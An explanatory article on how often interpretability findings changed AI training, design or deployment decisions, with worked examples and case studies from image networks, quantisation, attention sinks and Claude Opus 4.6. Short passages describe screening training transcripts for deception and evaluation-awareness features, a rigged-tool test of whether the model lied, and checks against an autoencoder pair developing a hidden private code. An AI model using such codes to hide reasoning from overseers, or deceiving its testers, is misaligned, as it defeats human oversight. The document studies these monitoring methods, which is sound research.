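# When looking inside an AI model changed how it was trained or deployed

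## What counts as an internal finding that changed a decision

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, seems to have helped Anthropic with a problem before it released its language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and found signs of a Russian-speaking user before anything in the prompt pointed to one. The team suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. They later found such examples.

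Evidence from inside a model might lead engineers to redesign the network, clean its training data, add a detector, edit the model or hold back its release. Many people in AI doubt that looking inside has much influence on such decisions. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists the doubts that researchers in the field keep meeting, including the view that engineering depends on concrete results and can do without "understanding". Judging each case requires some idea of what can be examined inside a model and a test for whether examining it changed a decision.

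### Tokens, activations and training

Most language models are transformers, a network design that works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect the word "river" a few words back. Another part transforms each list separately. The model then uses the last token's final list to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

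An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token (or, in an image model, for one patch of the image). In a large model the list has thousands of entries, and a reader can't interpret them just by looking at them. Activations change with every input, but the weights, which determine what each layer adds, are set during training and then stay fixed.

Training has several stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues this on a much smaller set of prompts paired with replies for the model to imitate. The mismatched Russian examples belonged to this stage. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, a more general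 technique in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The grader is then a model trained to imitate human judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among the methods used after pre-training. A fault can enter at any stage, and it isn't possible to tell which one from a bad reply.

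### Reading an activation, and pushing on it

Imagine a model whose activations have only three entries. At some token in an English message, the activation is (2, 1, 3), and an engineer wants to know whether the model is treating the writer as a native Russian speaker.

The engineer could train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. This requires activations from many messages whose writers' first language the engineer already knows. Fitting the probe to them yields one weight per entry and a constant, say 0.5, −1 and 1, with a constant of −1. The score for our token is then

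0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 2,

which the usual logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.88. Probes are cheap, since they need one multiplication per entry. They also answer only the question that somebody thought to ask.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a concept to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, each a direction in activation space, from a large dictionary. In the toy model it might rewrite (2, 1, 3) as 3 × (0, 0, 1) plus 1 × (2, 1, 0), with every other feature at zero. Researchers then look up the texts on which each feature is strongest. If (0, 0, 1) responds to mentions of Russia and (2, 1, 0) to informal late-night messages, they have learned something about this token without having looked for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai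 and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with probing, in which the user starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that matches, whereas an SAE user starts from the parts and asks what they do. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.6. It used features for deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it is in a test) to screen a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training.

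The Russian case used a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. The text is easy to read, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA produces false details about the prompt at a substantial rate, so they look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means.

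Features also act on one another, and an attribution graph maps how they affect each other and the output for a single prompt. In the toy model, the Russia feature might add 6 to the score of a Russian next word while a feature for English text subtracts 4, for a net gain of 2. A real graph corrected a suspicion that Opus 4.6 was lying on purpose. Testers had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected a lie because features related to deception were active. According to Anthropic, the graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report.

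All these tools read the activation, or estimate its effects, without changing anything. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe detects correlations, so the information might be in the activation without the model ever using it. Steering tests whether the model uses it by adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, while the model runs. Suppose the average activation is (1, 2, 1) for native English speakers and (1, 1, 3) for native Russian speakers. Subtracting the Russian average from the English one gives a steering vector of (0, 1, −2). Adding this to our token's activation produces (2, 2, 1). The probe's score falls from 2 to −1, and its probability from 0.88 to 0.27. These drops follow from the arithmetic alone, so the engineer still needs to check whether the model now replies in English.

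The size of the push matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale it to the activation it acts on:

h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector, ‖·‖ the length of a vector and α the strength. The toy push has an α of about 0.6. They tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit", using a vector that pointed from rabbits towards mice. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some lines were garbled.

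### Three questions to ask of a case

When a company changes a model and mentions that somebody had looked inside it, what they found may or may not have affected the decision. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts something as an action only if it is a human decision that "would not have been taken otherwise". This standard is useful, but published accounts rarely show directly that a decision meets it, so it helps to break the standard into parts.

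The company that made the decision usually documents it, often while presenting a new method. Its statement is good evidence of what it says it did, but not independent confirmation. Wording can also change between documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report finding data that matched their hypothesis about the Russian replies, while Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the same data as the data "that caused this". Neither account reports that anybody removed it. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for explanations of a model's changes to link every claim to the datasets, prompts and intervention settings behind it, and to separate correlations from the results of interventions, neither of which a one-line company statement does.

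*Did the internal finding come before the decision?* Papers tend to present results in a logical order, which may not be the order in which things happened, so an analysis done the week after a fix can look like the reason for it. A finding can also help people notice a fault without locating its cause, or locate the cause of a fault they had already noticed. With the Russian replies, the fault was first noticed in the model's behaviour, and its activations then gave a clue about where to look for the cause.

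*Would behaviour alone have led to the same decision?* A behavioural method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. This question is the hardest, because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence is a record of people trying behavioural methods first and failing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and designing new ones only once those have failed. Its list of simple methods also includes probes and steering, which are not behavioural. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other ("grading on a curve"), and would instead measure the gain over prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. Without such a comparison, one has to guess. For example,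 an engineer who had seen only the Russian replies might have found the same mismatched pairs by running a language detector over the fine-tuning data.

### Four grades

The answers sort cases into four grades. An invented company that sells hospitals a model for summarising medical letters can illustrate all of them.

A case is *decisive* if the internal finding prompted the change. Suppose the model passes every test, but an engineer browsing its SAE features notices one that responds to the test letters and to almost nothing else. The engineer discovers that those letters were accidentally included in the training data, and the company retrains the model without them. This case is decisive because nobody had a reason to check the training data for the letters before the engineer noticed the feature.

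An internal finding is *contributory* if it was one of several causes of the decision. For example, hospitals complain that a model's summaries leave out allergies. An audit of the training data suggests that one supplier's data may be at fault, and an attribution graph shows that the model relies on a page header that only this supplier uses. The company drops the supplier based on both pieces of evidence.

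If the complaints and the audit had instead settled the matter a week before the engineers drew the graph, and the graph matched them, the case would be *corroborating*. The finding would have confirmed what behaviour had already shown, and the supplier would have been dropped without it.

A *demonstration* does not change any deployed system. For example, university researchers might find the same reliance on page headers in a freely available model, remove it, and publish results showing that the summaries improve, while the hospitals keep using the system they already had.

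The grades rank the link between a finding and a decision, not the quality of the science. Readers may learn more from a demonstration with proper controls than from a decisive case that rests on two sentences in a company blog. The scales that Orgad and colleagues propose instead rate research by how concretely it specifies an action and how well that action has been validated, so research can reach the top of both scales without affecting a product. A decisive grade also doesn't require deep understanding. If a company acts on a probe's warning, the case counts even if nobody can explain how the network computes what the probe detected.

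A finding can be graded "prompted the change" even if the problem could have been found another way. The hospital company, for example, might have caught the leaked letters a month later with a plain text search. The grade describes only what happened, which is easier to establish than what would have happened without the finding.

### Why nobody has a good count

The most serious attempt at counting looked at research papers. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences on language processing and surveyed 138 people in the field. Among papers from other subfields that drew heavily on interpretability and analysis work, over a third proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from it. Most respondents thought that progress between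 2019 and 2024 would have been slower but still possible without such work, and 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large language models.

None of this counts decisions about products, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The definition of interpretability was also broad, covering studies of how models behave as well as of their inner workings. Potts credits interpretability "in a broad sense" with the better ways of encoding word order that made long inputs possible. Anyone who counts all careful analysis of networks as interpretability will find many successes.

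For products, the main obstacle is that companies choose what to publish. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40, a marked fall from the year before according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Even a published document may be incomplete. When the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it read a version containing five passages that are missing from the public one.

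Failures are even harder to see. A team that spends a month on probes, learns nothing and ships the model based on its ordinary tests has little reason to write that up. This makes the public record look better than actual practice. A company might also keep a success secret to avoid telling competitors how it fixed its data. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it deployed Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards "informed by the testing described here". That testing fills about two hundred pages and ranges from coding benchmarks to biology trials, with interpretability as one part. Readers can't tell from "informed by" whether the internal evidence weighed heavily in the decision or never came up.

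### Two forms of the sceptical claim

The strong sceptical claim is that internal evidence never changes an engineering decision. One well-documented decisive or contributory case is enough to refute it, but a corroborating case or even an impressive demonstration is not.

The weak form is that internal evidence rarely changes a decision that behavioural evidence would not have changed anyway. This is much harder to refute. A sceptic can accept that a reading of activations prompted a repair and still argue that a few more behavioural tests would have led to the same repair with less effort. A list of successes cannot refute "rarely" either, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Evidence against the weak form would have to come from decisions where engineers had already tried behavioural methods and failed, or from experiments in which two teams receive the same faulty model and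 only one is allowed to look inside it.

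## Network designs changed after unusual activations were found

Instead of looking inside a neural network, its designers can simply change something, train it again and see whether it makes fewer errors. The weak sceptical claim should therefore be well supported in network design.

### Filters in an early image network

In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the next best entry. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge. The filters in AlexNet's first layer were 11 pixels wide and moved four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

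In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed how to turn an activation back into a picture of what had caused it. They ran an image through the network, picked one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. Then they worked backwards, one layer at a time, until they reached the pixels. Where the network had kept only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, they put that value back in its original position, which they had recorded earlier. They then set negative values to zero and applied the layer's filters in reverse.

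Zeiler and Fergus found problems when they visualized AlexNet's first two layers. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and some seemed to be dead. The second layer showed aliasing (false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too coarsely), which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4. They cut that layer's filter width to 7 pixels and its stride to 2. Top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%, and top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

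The filter changes may not explain all of the improvement, because the new network also had full connections in three middle layers where AlexNet, which ran on two graphics cards, had only partial ones. Trial and error also worked, as top-5 error fell further, to 16.0%, when Zeiler and Fergus made those middle layers bigger. Filter width and stride are among the first settings a designer would vary, and a competitor with enough hardware would probably have found better values without the pictures. The pictures saved time, since each network took about 12 days to train on Zeiler and Fergus's one graphics card. Looking inside the network did prompt the design change, but only to a research model, so the case is a demonstration.

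### The dimensions that broke 8-bit compression

By 2022 the largest language models no longer fitted on the hardware that most researchers had. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each number in fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit method divides every number in a table by the largest absolute value in the table, multiplies by 127 and rounds:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|)

Suppose an activation has the entries 0.2, −0.5 and 1. Scaling them so that the largest becomes 127, then rounding, gives 25, −64 and 127, and reversing the scaling recovers the original values almost exactly. If the activation also has a fourth entry of 60, that entry becomes 127 instead, and the first three become 0, −1 and 2. These convert back to 0, −0.47 and 0.94, so the first value is lost and the other two are off by more than 5%.

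Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that simple 8-bit quantisation makes language models much worse at predicting text once they are large enough. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better; a perplexity of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. Quantisation raised perplexity from 14.43 to 15.11 in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but from 12.45 to 19.08 in a model with 13 billion. The quantised 13-billion-parameter model was worse than quantised models half its size.

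To find out why, they searched the activations of models of different sizes and recorded every dimension (a fixed position in the list) that held values of 6 or more across many layers and tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a passage of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these outliers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1000%, whereas zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. The software had to keep the outliers and store them precisely.

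The fix, LLM.int8(), splits each multiplication into two parts. It handles the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the remaining values, more than 99.9% of the total, in 8 bits, then adds the results. Perplexity for the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45. The method nearly halved the memory needed for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and let researchers run models of that size on one server with eight consumer graphics cards.

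Performance testing, measured by perplexity, showed that compression was failing, but not that six dimensions were to blame. Dettmers and colleagues also tried the natural next step, a separate scaling factor for each token's activation and each column of weights. This only brought perplexity down to 16.48, because almost every token has the outliers. Two other groups working at the same time used still finer scaling factors, and one of their methods, ZeroQuant, compressed a model with 20 billion parameters without loss. This was another way to solve the problem, but it required special low-level code for the graphics card. LLM.int8() also relied partly on testing, since its threshold of 6 is the point at which compression no longer worsened perplexity.

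Inspecting the activations still seems to have been decisive in this case. Bad scores prompted the researchers to look, but the fix treats a handful of dimensions differently, and the researchers could identify those dimensions only from the activations. Dettmers and colleagues released the fix as open-source software that works with Hugging Face's widely used model library. It changed how people run trained networks without changing the networks themselves, although the same outliers later led designers to alter the networks too.

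### Scratch space in image models

Meta's DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Other researchers use its activations as a starting point for their own tasks. DINOv2 did well on most of these tasks but badly with LOST, an algorithm that uses activations to find objects in images without labels. This was odd, because LOST had worked well with the original DINO.

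Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked for the difference in the activations. The final activation had a norm (its length as a vector) below 100 for most patches, but above 150 for 2.37% of them. The original DINO had no such outliers. The outliers were mostly in plain background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, about a third of the way through training.

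The researchers then trained probes to find out what information the outliers contained. Probes identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from ordinary patches, but only 22.8% of the time from outliers. Outliers contained more information about the whole image. Given a single patch, a probe identified the type of aircraft in the photograph 79.1% of the time from outliers, compared with 17.1% from ordinary patches. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise patches with little useful content, discard what was in them and use the space to store information about the whole image.

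They responded by adding registers, extra tokens that give the network another place to store information. Registers correspond to no part of the image and are not used in the output. Adding four increases computation by less than 2%. In networks trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. A probe on a register could identify aircraft nearly as well as a probe on the old outliers (71.1% against 73.3%), so the information had apparently moved to the registers.

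Registers brought small gains on ordinary benchmarks. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for labelling every pixel in a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9. Its LOST score on one standard set of photographs rose much more, from 35.3 to 55.4, but was still below the original DINO's 61.9. Registers also removed the outliers from OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, but its LOST score dropped slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

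A half-point difference on ImageNet would not have prompted anyone to look for a flaw. The low LOST score did, but it might have had many causes. However, the remedy already existed. Darcet and colleagues acknowledge that a language model called the Memory Transformer had used extra tokens in 2020 to improve translation, not to deal with outliers. Someone could have tried the same thing in vision and kept it because scores rose. The closest attempt added such tokens only during fine-tuning, and they did not carry over well between tasks. Discovering the outliers gave a reason to add the tokens from the start of training, so that discovery was decisive in the same way as the one behind LLM.int8().

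Registers were also used in released models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) tests pretrained versions of DINOv2 with and without them. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches came back when Meta scaled the next generation up to 7 billion parameters. The team trained one version with no remedy, one with four registers, and one with a modified attention calculation. Registers eliminated the outliers, while the modified attention left some behind. The developers used the norms, alongside the usual scores, to judge each design.

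Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) locates the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activations while the model runs, which imitates registers in an already trained network. Meta's engineers used registers before anyone had fully explained what the outliers contain. In October 2026, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* still described the outliers' content and their relation to registers as poorly understood.

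### Why language models stare at the first token

Researchers found similar behavior in language models at about the same time. A language model stores some numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and in a long conversation this cache outgrows the available memory. One simple fix is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested this with Meta's Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

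Xiao and colleagues plotted attention in a smaller Llama-2 model and found that, above the bottom two layers, it goes heavily to the first token, whatever that token is. The content of a book's first four tokens can hardly matter much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later, and when the researchers replaced those tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. They named these initial tokens attention sinks and traced them to a calculation called softmax.

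Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head gives every available token a score, x, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The head's output is a weighted sum of the tokens' values, which are lists of numbers computed from their activations. Each weight's denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights have to add up to one.

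This is awkward when none of the tokens are relevant to a head. Suppose there are three such tokens and each scores 0. Each gets a weight of 1/3. Lowering every score to −10 leaves the weights unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator. If each token's value is 1, the head outputs 1, just as it would if the tokens were relevant.

Adding another token in front, with a score of 4 and a value of 0, raises the denominator to 57.6, because exp(4) is about 54.6. The first token takes 95% of the weight and adds nothing to the output, while the other three share about 5%. The output is 0.05, so the head has almost no effect. But if the software drops the first token from its cache to save memory, the other three go back to 1/3 each and the output rises from 0.05 to 1. This happens in many heads, so it is not surprising that the model's predictions collapsed.

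A designer can solve the problem by adding one more term, exp(s), to the denominator:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ) + exp(s))

If s is 4, the three irrelevant tokens again share 5% of the weight, but the other 95% now goes to no token. The head no longer needs a sink, so dropping the first token does no harm. The head can still attend to a relevant token. If one of the three tokens scores 6, its weight is 403/460, or 88%.

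Xiao and colleagues tried two versions of this idea on small models with 160 million parameters. One fixed s at 0, which adds exactly 1 to the denominator, as Evan Miller had proposed earlier in 2023. That model still relied on its first few tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 with one of them in the cache and fell to 18.01 with four. The other version put a special token with learned values at the start of every training text. Its perplexity was 18.01 with that token as the only initial token in the cache.

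An engineer could have found the quick fix, keeping the first four tokens in the cache, without looking at any attention weights, because perplexity rises sharply as soon as those tokens are removed. According to Xiao and colleagues, several systems for running models, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, have adopted the method. The attention plots provided an explanation and led to the more ambitious idea of training models with a special token as a built-in sink. Ordinary benchmarks would have given little reason to try this, since models scored about the same with and without the token.

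### Two companies redesign attention

OpenAI used the extra term in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. Each attention head has its own learned term in the softmax denominator, which allows the head to "pay no attention to any tokens", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card compares this to Miller's proposal and to attention sinks, and cites work on both.

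We know which earlier work the design came from, but not why OpenAI chose it. OpenAI published no comparison of gpt-oss with and without the term. Its engineers may have been persuaded by the research on attention sinks, or they may have tried several versions of attention and kept the one with the best scores. On the public evidence, the discovery of sinks inside models was a contributing factor.

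The record is much fuller for Alibaba's Qwen models, and it begins with a study of performance. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of attention in models with up to 15 billion parameters. Most of the variants added a gate, which multiplies some quantity by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. The best variant put a separate gate on the output of each head. In the toy example, a gate of 0.05 would reduce an output of 1 to 0.05 without a sink.

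This gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Enlarging the model by 400 million parameters lowered it only to 5.964, while a smaller form of the gate, which added just 1.6 million, reached 5.792. The gate also kept training stable at learning rates that made the standard design fail. The researchers examined the activations only after these comparisons, and found that the sink had almost disappeared. They also looked at some of the weaker gates.

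| Change to attention | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Separate gates that never go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The shared gate achieved about 85% of the improvement in perplexity while leaving most of the sink in place, so removing the sink can't be the main reason gates help with ordinary text. The researchers' explanation is that, without a gate, two of the matrix multiplications in attention collapse into a single, rather limited one, and the gate keeps them separate.

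The sink may matter more for long documents. At 32,000 tokens, the standard and gated models scored almost the same on RULER, a test of long inputs. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position, the standard model scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to this adjustment, but say they have no rigorous theory of why.

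Alibaba put the gate into Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* gives the algebraic problem as the reason for adopting it, and separately mentions that the gate helps to eliminate sinks and very large activations, keeping the calculations numerically stable. The internal evidence therefore corroborated the choice by helping to explain a design that had already outperformed the alternatives.

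This case supports the sceptic more clearly than any of the others, since trial and error found the fix. But Yelysei Bondarenko and two co-authors had started from the activations and arrived at much the same design two years earlier, in 2023. As Qiu, Wang and colleagues note, the earlier work used gates in attention, in smaller text and image models, specifically to get rid of outliers that made compression difficult. The Qwen team knew of that work, so it did not rediscover the design independently, and few laboratories could afford to train dozens of models on hundreds of billions of tokens to find out where a gate should go.

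### What the 2026 models kept

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies for sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey from April, sorts them into gates, altered versions of softmax, learned biases like the one in gpt-oss, and changes to pre-training. The Qwen team has stayed with gates. According to Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention*, 12 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-Next use gated softmax attention, and the rest use a mechanism that needs less compute and compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that every generation from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 has used the same combination.

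It is less certain that the original evidence for gating still applies. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the published tests stopped at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, and used a design with full softmax attention in every layer. Models in use today are bigger, accept longer inputs and mix several kinds of layer.

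In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), Qiu, Huang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared the activations of two finished models with redesigned attention, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, with those of two models with standard attention, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Both redesigns had worked, since sinks on real tokens were weak in Qwen3-Next and absent in gpt-oss. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was 38.5, compared with more than 1,000 in Qwen3-235B. But all four models still had a few dimensions with unusually large values for nearly every token, the kind of outlier that Dettmers and colleagues had worked around in 2022.

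These dimensions seem to do for a whole activation what a sink does for a head. Before each main step, a transformer normalises the activation by dividing every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, so a single large entry can shrink the others. For (1, 1, 1, 1) the root mean square is 1, so nothing changes. For (1, 1, 1, 20) it is about 10, so the three ordinary entries shrink to about 0.1. The network then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. For the outlier dimensions this weight was tiny (0.006 in one example, where the average was 1), so the outliers had little direct effect on what came next.

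Forcibly limiting the outliers harmed the models, as expected if the network uses them. In test models with 2 billion parameters and standard attention, capping activations at 100 made training fail, and a cap of 1,000 made the final model slightly worse. Qiu, Huang and colleagues instead added a gate after the normalisation, called GatedNorm, so that the network could reduce activations directly. In a model that already had gated attention, this cut the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved predictions, with the loss falling from 1.957 to 1.951. Models with GatedNorm also lost only 1.2 points when compressed to 4 bits.

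A version of this gate appeared seven months later in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Qwen team released in August as an early preview of Qwen4. The model keeps four parallel copies of the running activation, and LMSYS describes GatedNorm-style gates that control how much each layer reads from them. The idea came out of an analysis of activations, so that analysis was at least a contributing cause, although a team that had already tried gates in five positions might well have tried this one next without examining any outliers. LMSYS, however, says the new design is meant to improve the flow of information between layers, and does not mention outliers.

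## Faulty training data traced through a model's activations

Designers can judge a new network by training it and comparing test scores. These scores are less useful when the training data is faulty, because the test data usually comes from the same collection and has the same fault.

An image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, had scores that matched the best of the time, including its score for horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine how the classifier reached its answers. This method starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs to each step until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score, and plotting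 them produces a heat map of what the decision depended on. For some photographs, the hottest area was the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and other photographs generally didn't.

The researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, and the classifier became much less confident. They pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the answer changed from "car" to "horse". Neither test requires access to the classifier's inner workings, but somebody first had to suspect the tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.)

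The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of system that isn't a neural network. A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider. For some aeroplane pictures, though, it used the plain strips added at the edges to make each picture square. The researchers missed this flaw when they looked through the network's heat maps by hand, but found it after using software to sort the maps into groups.

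Lapuschkin and colleagues presented these findings as a warning about test scores rather than as a repair. In a follow-up, *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied the sorting method to the much larger ImageNet collection and developed ways to make networks rely less on such artefacts. The horse classifier was a research model, so the case is a demonstration.

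### Turning an activation into text and back

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, even though nothing in the prompts seemed unusual. A heat map, which shows people where to look in a photograph, is less helpful in such cases. Anthropic's researchers investigated the replies with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, and its reconstructor turns that description back into an activation.

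Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the verbalizer and the reconstructor from copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should be. The software replaces the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. After it reads the description, a simple learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

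Training tries to make the guess, ĥ, as close as possible to the original activation, h. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A loss means little without something to compare it with. The researchers compare it with the loss from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time, and call the result the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

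FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average for both gives a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor can use the descriptions to guess (0.75, 0.25) for the first and (0.25, 0.75) for the second, the squared distance falls to 0.125, so the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

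An untrained copy of the model produces nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as if it were a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then lists what a language model would probably need to keep track of at that point to predict the next words. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

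The verbalizer then trains with reinforcement learning. It writes a description of an activation, the reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that description, and the verbalizer's reward is higher the smaller the squared distance between the recreation and the original. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions with supervised learning, using the original activation as the target. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

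This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE went up. To check the finished NLAs for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the words.

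The descriptions still include made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the general theme right, as it usually does, but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could measure that rate only for claims about the prompt, which they could check against the text. When a description is about what the model believes or intends, there is nothing to check it against. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might add inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

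### Replies in the wrong language

The best-documented Russian reply was to a distressed message in English from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother sleeps in the next room. Signs of Russian appeared before the word "vodka". Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that at the word "next", well before "vodka", the verbalizer produced the phrase "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described the message as "broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature that makes words such as "Moscow" more likely also became active at "next". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

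The team then ran the verbalizer over five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched its descriptions for language names. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

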